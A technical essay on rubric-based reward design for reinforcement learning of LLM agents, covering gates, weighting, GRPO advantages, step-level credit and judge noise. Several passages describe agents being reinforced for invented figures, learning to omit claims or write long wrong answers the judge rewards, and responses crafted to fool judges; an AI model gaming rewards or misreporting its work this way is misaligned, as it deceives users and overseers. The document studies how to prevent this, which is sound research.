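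The second and third reward columns use groups of criteria, and a group earns the combined weight of its criteria only if the answer meets all of them. The value of meeting one criterion therefore depends on how often the model meets the others in its group. If a group has two other criteria and the model meets each of them half the time, independently, then meeting the third earns a quarter of the group's weight on average. If the model nearly always meets the other two, meeting the third earns almost all of the weight. The rewritten groups also have a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

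Large all-or-nothing groups of criteria leave little to learn from, because responses to the same prompt often get the same reward. When the researchers put all the criteria for a prompt into one group, about two thirds of the sampled GRPO groups had identical rewards. The same would happen in the Steam task, where all four episodes fail criterion 5 and would earn 0. With one all-or-nothing group per ATLAS category, A and B earn 0.6, C earns 0.4 and D earns 0. C's invention then gets an advantage of exactly zero, because 0.4 is the average reward, but listing five threads earns no more than listing three.

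A weighted sum also ignores dependencies between criteria. An agent that wrongly names the second game on the chart but reports that game's subreddit perfectly still earns 0.82 if it fails only the criteria on naming the right game and matching the tool outputs. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents the dependencies as a graph and uses it to adjust the judge's scores before adding them up.

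### Gates

A gate sets the reward to zero after certain failures, so nothing else in the episode can make up for them. Lyu and colleagues use one in SynthAgent:

$$r = I \cdot \frac{s + u}{2}$$

Here *s* is the share of subgoals completed, *u* is the share of required questions to the user that the agent asked, and *I* is 0 if the agent took a forbidden action and 1 otherwise. (The paper's printed formula omits the division by 2, but its text describes the result as an average.) In the newsletter task, which has seven subgoals and five required questions or confirmations, a subgoal such as transcribing a recording is worth 0.07, while a confirmation such as checking the recording's length with the user is worth 0.10.

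A gate is most useful when a bad result can look almost right. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent benchmark, has a task where the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. Most of the score depends on how much of the finished surface lies within 0.3 mm of the reference. But the score is zero if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, however close the shape is.

Some gates allow partial failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model zero reward if its response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, but allows one to be partly met. *RUBAS* applies the penalty only to the category in which the violation occurred.

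The table shows GRPO advantages for the four Steam episodes, with a gate on invented figures in the last two columns.

| Episode | Invention caught, no gate | Invention missed | Caught, with gate | Gate also fires wrongly on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest about gaps | +0.86 | +0.57 | +1.01 | −0.91 |
| B: three threads | +0.46 | +0.22 | +0.80 | +1.50 |
| C: invented counts | +0.38 | **+0.89** | **−1.49** | −0.91 |
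| D: only the game | −1.70 | −1.68 | −0.32 | +0.32 |

In the first column, the judge correctly fails C on both relevant criteria. Training still reinforces the invention, because D lowers the group's average to 0.764, below C's 0.838. If the judge misses the invention, C earns 1.0 and gets the largest advantage. With the gate, C earns 0 and training discourages it.

The gate also changes the other episodes' advantages. The zero widens the spread of rewards, so the gap between A's and B's advantages shrinks from 0.41 to 0.21, and training favours five threads over three less strongly. D's advantage rises from −1.70 to −0.32, although D is no better than before.

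A gate that affects only the grounding category, as in RUBAS, would be a compromise. If it set C's grounding score to zero, C would earn 0.730 and its advantage would be about −0.04, so training would do little to reinforce or discourage the invention.

### What a gate costs when the judge is wrong

The gate has no effect when the judge misses an invention, but it still lowers the average reward for inventing. Suppose the judge catches an invention with probability *p*. Without a gate, C gets 1.0 if the invention is missed and 0.838 if it is caught, for an average of 1 − 0.162*p*. This is below A's 0.930 only if *p* is above 43%. With the gate, C gets 0 if the invention is caught, so its average is 1 − *p*, and the judge has to catch only about 7% of inventions for honesty to get the higher average reward.

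False alarms are more damaging. In the last column of the table, the judge wrongly decides that A invented a figure, perhaps because the log cut off the tool output. Without a gate, this lowers A's advantage from +0.86 to +0.55. With a gate, the advantage falls from +1.01 to −0.91, and training discourages the honest answer as strongly as the dishonest one. Training even reinforces D, which gave up after naming the game.

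Agents can also learn to avoid false alarms by making fewer claims. Episode A makes ten claims that the judge has to check: the game, the subreddit, five titles and three counts. B makes eight. If the judge wrongly rejects each true claim with probability *q*, their average rewards are

$$0.930\,(1-q)^{10} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.852\,(1-q)^{8}$$

Above a *q* of about 4%, B earns more than A, so the agent would learn to leave out threads.

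It therefore makes sense to put gates on failures that code can detect. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, takes the weighted share of criteria the agent meets and multiplies it by a gate that is 0 if the agent fails any mandatory requirement. Some criteria automatically fail if a deterministic check fails. These include all 25 criteria on required actions, which are also mandatory. For C, the coded check on comment counts described earlier could trigger the gate.

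Using code for part of the grading also makes the judge harder to fool. Yu and colleagues wrote responses designed to fool their judge and measured how often it gave credit for criteria the responses failed. The rate was 18.0% when the model only extracted a value and a program compared it with the right answer, and 21.2% when the model also made the comparison. Even the lower rate is high for a gate meant to stop cheating. On ordinary responses, the two methods were about equally accurate.

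When only a judge can detect a failure, I would require a second judge to confirm it before setting the reward to zero. This reduces false alarms but misses more real violations, a tradeoff that seems worthwhile given the break-even figures.

### Leaving the weighing to the judge

The trainer can also let the judge weigh the criteria instead of using a formula. In this method, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria, with labels such as "essential" or "optional", and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Code then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

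A judge that gives one overall rating can take account of things that a sum misses. For example, it can recognise that the right threads for the wrong game are worthless, or that an invented count makes the real ones less useful. Nobody has to choose numerical weights. But the trainer can't see how the judge weighed the criteria, so a strange reward is harder to trace to a particular criterion than it would be with a sum. Two similar episodes may also get the same whole-number rating.

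Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with implicit aggregation, and they describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the formulas more directly because it kept the wording of the medical criteria unchanged. On separate criteria written by physicians, the model trained with a weighted sum scored 26.0, compared with 34.9 for all-or-nothing groups and 36.7 for implicit aggregation. The untrained model scored 54.1, so changing the formula recovered only part of the loss. These were single written answers, and weighing 12 criteria at once may be harder for a judge over a long agent episode.

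### Adding a success signal

Sometimes a task has a clear test of success, but the agent passes it so rarely that it learns little. Partial scores can then show which failures came closest. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) does this for Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter agent from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. For tasks that require tool calls, each episode gets a success signal of 0 or 1 and a rubric score, which is the share of criteria met, without weights. The developers compute a separate advantage for each and combine them:

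$$A_i = A_i^{\text{success}} + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{episode } i \text{ failed}] \cdot A_i^{\text{rubric}}$$

The rubric part compares failed episodes only with one another. Successful episodes get no rubric part because they already meet every criterion, and adding it would count the same achievement twice.

Suppose one episode in a group succeeds and three fail, and the failures meet 80%, 60% and 40% of the criteria. The success signal alone gives +1.73 to the success and −0.58 to each failure. With the rubric part added, the failures get +0.03, −0.58 and −1.19, so training has almost no effect on the best failure and discourages the worst one more strongly than the success signal alone would.

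If every episode fails, the advantages depend only on the rubric scores. None of the four Steam episodes meets all the criteria, so their advantages would be +0.43, +0.21, +0.21 and −0.85. The episode with the invention gets the same +0.21 as the one with three honest threads. This case matters for Agents-A1, whose developers chose just 64 hard training tasks on which the model often came close but failed.

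The formula is based on *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method for mathematics that does the opposite and adds the rubric part only to correct answers. In the paper's tests, a model trained on rubric scores alone learned to write long, wrong answers that the judge scored highly. Restricting the rubric to correct answers prevents this. The rubric part also keeps training going when every answer in a group is correct, because it still separates careful reasoning from lucky guesses. In Agents-A1, the rubric can't separate successful attempts this way, because they all meet every criterion.

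A simpler option is to multiply the success signal by the rubric score, but Tan and colleagues found that this barely improved on the success signal alone. With multiplication, GRPO normalises differences in success and rubric score together, and the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for much of the spread. In a group with two wrong answers and two correct ones whose rubric scores are 1 and 0.5, the correct answers' advantages differ by 1.2 with multiplication and by 2 with separate normalisation.

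However, separate normalisation can make training discourage a correct answer more than a wrong one. Suppose a group of 16 has ten correct answers, nine with perfect reasoning and one with a lower rubric score. The lower-scoring correct answer gets a total advantage of −2.2, while the wrong answers get −1.3. Such a reversal can't happen in groups of eight or fewer. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) prevents it by combining the two advantages so that an answer the main reward disfavours never ranks above one it favours.

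### Equal weights, unequal influence

When the judge gives graded scores, a criterion's influence also depends on how decisively the judge marks it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by this gain.

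Suppose a judge gives 0.9 when a response lists exactly five threads and 0.1 when it doesn't, but 0.7 when the response matches the tool outputs and 0.5 when it doesn't. Meeting the first criterion raises its score by 0.8, and meeting the second by 0.2. With the rubric's weights of 9 and 6, the first criterion has six times as much influence on the reward as the second, even though its weight is only one and a half times as large.

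Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even when they had correct labels for every criterion. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion. Their own method instead uses the typical high and low scores in the group to limit how much any one criterion can separate two responses. It ranked responses better than the other methods they compared.

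Their results also complicate the case for yes/no marks. The 75.3% came from scores based on how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as the judge's next word. Using only the yes/no verdicts lowered it to 31.4%. Much of the drop seems to come from ties, which count as errors here. Converting the same scores to probabilities, which pushes most of them close to 0 or 1 but keeps small differences, still gave 74.6%. If the judge's probabilities are available, a trainer can ask a yes/no question and use the probability of "yes" as the score. But the small differences that break ties have to reflect quality, because GRPO will magnify them.

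### When the rewards are almost equal

Suppose four equally good episodes earn 0.82, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81. The standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. These advantages are as large as those in the quiet-room example, where the rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

A judge can easily produce a difference of 0.02 by accident. In the earlier scoring example, the grounding score for one episode could reasonably be 0.6 or 0.83, depending on which claims the judge counted. Under the assumed ATLAS weights, that choice alone changes the reward by 0.021.

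One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in this group would be only +0.01 and −0.01. Another is to set a minimum for the standard deviation. Tan and colleagues include a very small minimum to avoid dividing by zero, but a trainer could set it much higher. With a minimum of 0.05, the two advantages would be +0.2 and −0.2, while the Steam group's advantages would not change because its standard deviation is 0.19. To choose the minimum, the trainer can have the judge score the same episodes several times and measure how much the rewards vary.

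Yu and colleagues instead stretch small differences on purpose. When a program scores how closely a text matches the reference, a text with one mistake and a text with ten may both score above 0.9. If all scores in a group are above a threshold, their method spreads them between 0.5 and 1, so scores of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.67 and 1. This is reasonable when a program measures real differences, but with an LLM judge it could magnify noise even before GRPO does.

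Stretching the scores also causes a problem with the gate. As printed, the gate applies to the stretched scores, and any score of at least 0.5 but below 1 counts as partly met. A response that scores 0.98 on two essential criteria before stretching would therefore earn nothing if the best response in its group scores 0.99 on both.

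## Assigning the reward within a long episode

Once a formula has turned the marks into one number, the trainer must decide which parts of the episode that number should affect. Standard GRPO gives every token the agent wrote the same advantage. In the Steam episode with invented comment counts, both tool calls were correct and only the final answer was wrong. Training would discourage the correct calls along with the answer if the episode scored below its group's average, and would reinforce the invented counts along with the calls if it scored above.

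Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, says it is qualitatively harder for agents than for models that only reason, because agents have longer episodes and more complex environments. Many rubric criteria concern one particular step, so the trainer could reward each step on its own criteria, such as the Reddit call for the right subreddit and the answer for its counts. In the most direct test of this idea, rewarding steps separately did worse in the end.

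### One checklist, three ways to assign credit

In CM2, Zhang and colleagues separated how finely the criteria divide up the task from how finely the trainer spreads the reward over the episode. They kept the yes/no checklists the same and varied only the spread of the reward.

After every step, the judge reads the conversation so far and marks which items the agent has now met. An item counts at the step where it changes from unmet to met, provided the agent had already met the items it depends on. Zhang and colleagues used these marks in three ways:

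- **Per episode.** Code adds up the weights of the items met in each turn, averages the turns, and compares the result with the group's other episodes, as in standard GRPO.
- **Per turn.** Code compares each turn's total with the same turn in the other episodes, so a good second turn doesn't benefit from a good first one.
- **Per step.** Code compares episodes item by item, and each step's advantage depends only on the items still open when the step began.

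For the step-level version, let *b*ᶜ be the share of episodes in the group that met item *c*. The advantage of step *s* is a weighted average over the open items:

$$A_s = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\,(\tilde r_{s,c} - b_c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

Here *r̃* is 1 if the agent met the item at this step or a later one, and 0 if it never did. Earlier steps get credit too because an item may take several steps to meet.

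Suppose one item requires the reply to give the comment counts returned by the tool, and it depends on an earlier item, fetching the threads. Half of the group's episodes meet it. In one that does, the agent fetches the threads in step 2, needlessly repeats the same call in step 3 and answers in step 4. For this item, steps 3 and 4 each get +0.5. In an episode that never reports the counts, every step after the threads arrive gets −0.5. The method therefore doesn't distinguish a useful step from a wasted one if both come before the item is met.

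At first, models learned fastest with step-level credit and slowest with episode-level credit, with turn-level credit in between. Later the order reversed. The reward on held-out conversations collapsed earliest and most severely with step-level credit, while with episode-level credit it stayed more stable and kept improving. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much the timing of a collapse varies between runs. They concluded that rewards should be "sparse in assignment; dense in criteria", meaning many criteria but one reward per episode, and trained their final model this way.

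CM2 also compared groups of 24 and 48 episodes, both with episode-level credit. The larger group consistently earned higher rewards. One reason is that CM2 ends a conversation early if the agent fails an essential item, because the next scripted user message would no longer fit. If 70% of episodes survive each turn, only about 8 out of 24 reach the fourth turn, compared with about 16 out of 48. The larger group gives a more reliable average for late turns, but it also doubles the number of episodes to generate and judge.

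### Is judge noise enough to explain the collapse?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the yes/no marks. They say that finer credit brings the remaining errors into the updates more often, and that GRPO's normalisation can amplify them. However, they also report that they replaced the standard deviation in the normalisation's denominator with 1. If they did so in this comparison too, dividing by a small standard deviation can't have caused the collapse.

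Averaging a rubric's marks into one episode-level reward can obscure the effect of a single criterion. Suppose a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria and the judge gets each mark wrong 10% of the time, independently. The error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for one mark and about 0.09 for the average of all 12. But meeting one more criterion raises that criterion's own mark by 1 and the average by only 0.08. The average is noisier relative to the effect of one criterion because each step's reward also includes the errors on 11 criteria that may have nothing to do with that step.

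Unlike episode-level credit, step-level credit can go wrong when the judge marks an item as met at the wrong step. Suppose the agent meets an item at step 6 but the judge marks it as met from step 3 onwards. The episode's total is still correct, but with step-level credit the item closes at step 3, so step 6 gets no credit for meeting it. Marking the conversation after every step gives the judge many chances to make this mistake. This seems a more likely way for judge noise to cause collapse than the number of updates alone, but CM2 doesn't test it.

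The cause may also lie outside the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict what an environment will return after an action. When its developers split each episode into several samples, training quickly collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the long beginning that the samples shared, and using only one turn per episode solved the problem. CM2's task is different, but the result suggests that training on many overlapping pieces of the same episode is a separate risk.

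Zhang and colleagues expect step-level credit to become workable if the marks are accurate enough, for example with a stronger judge or a majority vote.

### Paying for new progress

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives credit at every step using only fixed rules instead of a judge, which is one way to get more accurate marks. Before training, GPT-5.6-sol writes 15 rules for each environment, and code fills in the details of each task. Five rules detect useful new information, five detect completed operations, and five detect invalid actions such as malformed commands or repeated calls that change nothing.

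A shortage of successful episodes motivated TRCA. When the team sampled episodes from a small untrained model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success at all. The model would have learned nothing from those groups if it were rewarded only for success. Yet human annotators and a language model found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed episodes.

The step reward has two parts. The first pays for every useful action and subtracts for invalid ones. The second pays only for positive criteria that no earlier step in the episode had met:

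$$r_t = 0.2\, r_t^{\text{every time}} + 0.8\, r_t^{\text{first time}}$$

The first time an agent meets a criterion, it earns the full reward *w*, and each repeat earns 0.2*w*. Five repeats therefore earn as much as the first time, unless a rule for invalid actions also penalises them. Rewarding only the first time would prevent this, but on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, it lowered success from 92.0% to 88.3%.

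The trainer adds up the rewards from each step to the end of the episode, with later ones counting slightly less, and compares the total with those of similar situations in other episodes. The final outcome also stays in the reward. These are the success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
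|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final outcome only | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO, compares actions taken in the same state | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GraphGPO, links states to successful endings | 91.7 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. TRCA's lead over GRPO is large, but its lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is well within the variation between runs. On seven sets of search questions, TRCA averaged 45.4% with a 3B model and 48.4% with a 7B model, compared with 43.5% and 47.3% for the best alternative at each size.

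TRCA also learned faster. On one type of ALFWorld task, it reached 69.2% after 3,840 episodes, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400. The paper reports no collapse, and TRCA's overall results varied by less than three points between runs.

### Moving credit without adding any

Rules like TRCA's need an environment that reports its state clearly. *DRACO* addresses tasks that need an LLM judge and uses no success signal in training. Its judge, GPT-5.4, reads each finished episode once. For every criterion, it returns pass, fail or not applicable and names the steps responsible. The episode's reward is passes minus failures, divided by passes plus failures.

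GRPO then computes the episode's advantage *A* as usual, and DRACO redistributes it. The quality *Q*ⱼ of step *j* is the share of passes among the criteria that name it. In an episode with a positive advantage, the step's weight *w*ⱼ is *Q*ⱼ, so good steps get more of the credit. In an episode with a negative advantage it is 1 − *Q*ⱼ, so bad steps get more of the blame. With *n*ⱼ tokens in the step and *N* in all steps together, each token in the step gets

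$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\, w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

In a version of the Steam episode with invented counts, the two tool calls have 50 tokens each and the answer has 200. The criteria that name the calls all passed, so the calls' quality is 1. The answer has equal numbers of passed and failed criteria, so its quality is 0.5.

| Episode's advantage | Each token in the two calls | Each token in the answer |
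|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| +1 | +2.4 | +0.3 |

If the episode scores below average, the answer gets the entire penalty. If it scores above average, the invention still gets some reinforcement, but much less than under plain GRPO, where it would get +1. In both cases the token values add up to 300 times the episode's advantage, as in plain GRPO, so the judge can credit the wrong steps but can't increase the total or turn a reward into a penalty.

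The method could still credit the wrong steps. In the training run, the judge named the typical step for just one criterion, so a single verdict often determined the step's quality rating. The researchers evaluated the method by its final results and did not check whether the judge had named the right steps.

### Rewriting the criteria during training

DRACO also replaces its criteria as the agent improves. For each task, the judge proposes criteria from the instructions, then adds more after reading each sampled episode, including some that describe ways the agent failed. The judge merges the proposals, and code drops any criterion that every episode in the group met.

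The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps with 457 functions. They tested new criteria and step-level credit separately and together. The figures are success rates, and the second column counts only tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts:

| Training reward | AppWorld, normal | Same, all three attempts | AppWorld, harder | τ-bench banking |
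|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.4 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Unit tests, per episode | 80.0 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed criteria, per episode | 81.1 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed criteria, per step | 81.9 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New criteria, per episode | 82.1 | 66.3 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New criteria, per step | **85.3** | **72.8** | **61.5** | **20.4** |

On the normal tasks, step-level credit added 3.2 points with new criteria but only 0.8 with fixed ones. Based on the training logs, this is probably because the agent soon passed about 95% of the fixed criteria. When an episode passes every criterion, the formula gives each step an equal share of the credit, whatever the step did. By the last quarter of training, step-level credit no longer distinguished between steps in 91.9% of episodes with fixed criteria, compared with 56.5% with new ones.

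Much of DRACO's gain over its fixed rubric might come from using criteria specific to each task, rather than from changing the rubric during training. The fixed rubric applied the same 21 general criteria, such as "Protects secret values", to all 90 tasks, while the new criteria were mostly specific to one task. For example, when a user asked to follow the artists of every indie song in their playlists, one criterion required the agent to use only the user's own playlists. DRACO did not test rubrics that are specific to each task but stay fixed, as in ATLAS and CM2, so its results don't show that a rubric has to change during training.

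The gains also come from a single training run per setting, and each score is an average over the last three saved versions of the model. Training with random rewards raised the normal AppWorld score to 74.0, so part of the improvement over the starting model did not come from the rubric.

Training remained stable for all 100 updates, and step-level credit seemed to help. With new criteria but episode-level credit, the share of episodes that ended with a submitted answer swung widely for the first 30 updates and sometimes fell below 30%. With step-level credit, that share settled within about 40 updates.

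### A rubric model that learns with the agent

In DRACO the criteria change but the judge stays the same. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, also train the judge. A second model, about the same size as the agent, writes three criteria for each action and scores the action against them from −1 to 1. The average of the three scores is the step's reward *s*ₜ. Both models learn from the same episodes, and the rubric model learns to make its step scores add up to the final outcome *R*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

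$$\text{loss} = \Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

A penalty also keeps the wording of the criteria close to the starting version. Otherwise the rubric model could write meaningless criteria that happened to produce convenient scores. For the first few passes through the data, the agent trains on the final outcome alone, so the rubric model has time to improve before its scores are used. After that, each action's reward is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, compared with the average for steps at a similar position.

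The tasks were questions that require combining facts from several searches, with a limit of three or six searches. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers with Qwen3-4B as the agent:

| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model after imitating good episodes) | 35.4 | 60.8 | 23.2 |
| Rubric that changes during training, fixed judge (RLER) | 32.2 | 61.0 | 24.4 |
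| Fixed rubric for each question, fixed judge | 38.0 | 61.4 | 26.6 |
| Scores for each step without a rubric (AgentPRM) | 38.6 | 62.0 | 25.8 |
| Final outcome only (Search-R1) | 39.4 | 63.4 | 24.8 |
| Final outcome only (R1-Searcher) | 41.0 | 62.0 | 26.0 |
| ARCO | **42.8** | **65.2** | **27.4** |

ARCO also scored highest on all three datasets with a Llama model as the agent. But each test had only 500 questions, so a score of 42.8% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and several of its leads are smaller than that.

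The RLER row shows that rewriting a rubric's criteria does not guarantee a better reward. RLER scored below the fixed rubric in all six comparisons, and on HotpotQA the Qwen agent ended up worse than before reinforcement learning.

The step scores are weaker evidence of good credit assignment than the final results suggest. Tian and colleagues checked how well each score separated episodes that ended correctly from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for final answers reached 0.82 to 0.87, but scores for searches reached only 0.58 to 0.65, because the loss constrains the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the steps. The loss also can't penalise a lucky guess. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find out when a certain professor's university was founded. If it correctly guesses "1755" without searching, the episode has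 only one step, and the loss pushes that step's score towards 1.

ARCO's results don't show whether training stayed stable. For each method, Tian and colleagues report only the saved version of the model that scored best on the evaluation questions, so a collapse later in training would not change the table.

### Do these results contradict CM2?

None of the three repeated CM2's experiment, and they differ from it in almost everything that could affect stability.

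| | CM2, per step | TRCA | DRACO | ARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who marks the steps | Small LLM judge, after every step | Fixed rules | GPT-5.4, after the episode | Trained rubric model |
| Tool results | Recorded, or invented by an LLM | From the environment | From the environment | Retrieved passages |
| Final outcome in the reward | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Link between step credit and the whole episode | None | Adds an episode-level advantage | Total stays the same | Scores should add up to the outcome |
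| Later collapse | Yes | None reported | None in 100 updates | Results can't show it |

TRCA is the easiest to reconcile with CM2 because its rules give the same mark every time. If judge noise causes the collapse, TRCA should be stable, and it seems to be. DRACO is harder to reconcile because it uses an LLM judge and has no success signal. But its judge, GPT-5.4, is probably more accurate than CM2's small model, and it is given the complete episode before it judges which steps were responsible.

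Another DRACO run suggests that a first-rate judge isn't essential. The agent judged its own episodes, with three votes per criterion, and reached 81.1% on the normal AppWorld tasks. Training didn't collapse, although a simpler version of this judge grew more lenient over time. The simpler judge gave false credit on 22.1% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 marked as failed in the first quarter of training, and on 34.9% in the last. The agent's score was lower than with GPT-5.4 as judge and episode-level credit, and there was no self-judged run with episode-level credit for comparison.

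Tying step credit to the whole episode may matter as much as the judge. In CM2's step-level version, the item scores replaced the episode's advantage. The three later methods all tie step credit to an episode-level quantity, as does other recent work. *TRACE* (2026) derives rewards for each turn from a final answer that a program can check. In *StraTA* (2026), the agent flags its own bad steps, which are penalized on top of the outcome reward. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge to pick one short stretch of a successful episode where the agent avoided a mistake that recurs in the failed ones, and gives that stretch extra credit.

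The length of training could also explain the difference. DRACO's 100 updates used about 9,600 episodes, while a single pass through CM2's 7,500 training conversations, with 48 episodes each, would take 360,000. DRACO may have stopped before any collapse. Running DRACO's credit rule with CM2's judge and tools, for as long as CM2 trained, would show which of these differences matters.

### What to try first

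For a task that needs an LLM judge, the safest starting point is CM2's final setup, with detailed criteria, one reward per episode and as large a group as the budget allows. This setup also requires fewer verdicts. For a turn with ten steps and five checklist items, the judge gives up to 50 verdicts if it marks every step, but only five if it marks the finished turn. Asking the judge to name the steps behind each verdict is still useful, because a person can then check a sample of them. If they are mostly right, DRACO's rule is a good next experiment because it leaves the episode's total reward unchanged. Where fixed rules can recognise progress, as in TRCA, step-level credit is a reasonable choice from the start.

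The training reward alone is a poor guide to when to adjust training, especially if the criteria keep changing. DRACO's agent passed about 74% of its new criteria on average, but 91.3% of the fixed list on the same episodes. A trainer therefore needs a fixed rubric on held-out tasks and, if possible, a separate measure of success.

| Sign | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays flat from the start, and most groups have equal scores | Too little to compare | Easier tasks, or step-level credit from fixed rules |
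| Few episodes reach the later turns | Unreliable averages for those turns | A larger group |
| Nearly every episode passes every criterion, but many tasks still fail | Criteria no longer separate good from bad | New criteria based on current failures |
| Held-out reward rises quickly with step-level credit, then falls | The instability seen in CM2 | Return to a version from before the fall and use episode-level credit |
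| Training reward rises while the separate measure of success falls | False credit | A better judge or rubric, since moving the credit won't help |

A short early dip is not enough reason to change the method, since the swings in DRACO's episode-level run faded without intervention. CM2's curves suggest starting with step-level credit for its speed and switching to episode-level credit before the collapse, but none of these papers tried that order. ARCO does the opposite, starting with the outcome and adding step scores once the rubric model has caught up.

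## Why separate criteria can reduce noise, and when they mislead

Instead of marking 12 criteria, a judge could simply answer whether the agent did everything the user asked. Twelve answers take more work than one, and each can be wrong. Dash and colleagues at Cohere, an AI company, worked out when splitting the question still gives a better training signal. In their method, Soft-RLVR, the judge answers yes or no to each item on a checklist, and the reward is the fraction of yes answers.

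### Averaging independent marks

Suppose a judge returns 1 (yes) with probability *μ* and 0 (no) otherwise. The variance of its answer, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is *μ*(1 − *μ*). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when yes and no are equally likely.

Now suppose the judge marks *K* criteria and its errors are independent, so an error on one criterion doesn't make an error on another more or less likely. The variance of the average mark is then

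$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4K}$$

because each term in the sum is at most 0.25. For 12 criteria the limit is 0.021, a twelfth of the limit for a single verdict.

Unequal weights reduce the benefit. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) replaces *K* with an effective number of criteria, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. GPT-5's Steam rubric has 12 criteria and an effective number of 11.5, so its weights barely reduce the benefit. If one criterion had a weight of 10 and the other 11 had a weight of 1, the effective number would be only about 4.

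### Why one judge's errors go together

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If each mark has variance *σ*² and the errors on any two criteria have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\bigl(1+(K-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With 12 criteria, a variance of 0.25 per mark and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.135. That is more than six times the figure for independent errors and over half the figure for a single verdict. Adding more criteria would barely help, because the variance can't fall below *ρσ*², which is 0.125 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how many independent votes a panel of judges is equivalent to. By its formula, these 12 criteria are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

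When one judge scores a whole episode, a single error can affect several criteria at once. A fluent final answer may create a good impression that raises every mark, which psychologists call the halo effect. The judge can also misread something that several criteria depend on. In the Steam task, a judge that mistakes votes for comments will probably mark thread details, grounding and Reddit parameters wrongly. If part of the log is cut, the judge lacks that evidence for every criterion that depends on it.

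*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect by having 12 models score student essays on five competencies. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality and judge severity, the remaining errors on different competencies had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Among six cheaper models, scoring each competency in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. If 12 yes/no criteria behaved the same way, separate calls would lower the maximum variance of their average from 0.092 to 0.058.

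This is a better argument for separate calls than Scale AI's comparison, in which they barely changed how often the judge agreed with experts. Errors can become less correlated even if they are just as frequent. Still, essay scores are only a rough guide to yes/no marks on agent episodes.

Separate calls can't fix errors that come from missing evidence or the model's blind spots, and a second judge may not fix them either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different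 families. Both correlations are between judges answering the same question, so they show only that a correlation of 0.5 is a plausible assumption for one judge answering different questions.

Asking the same judge again removes even less noise. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge marked ten fixed responses ten times each, and its marks agreed 98.3% of the time. A judge this consistent will usually repeat its mistakes. Repeated marks can still identify badly worded criteria, and *RAR^2* (2026) uses them to drop criteria that the judge marks inconsistently. It outperformed its baselines on three benchmarks.

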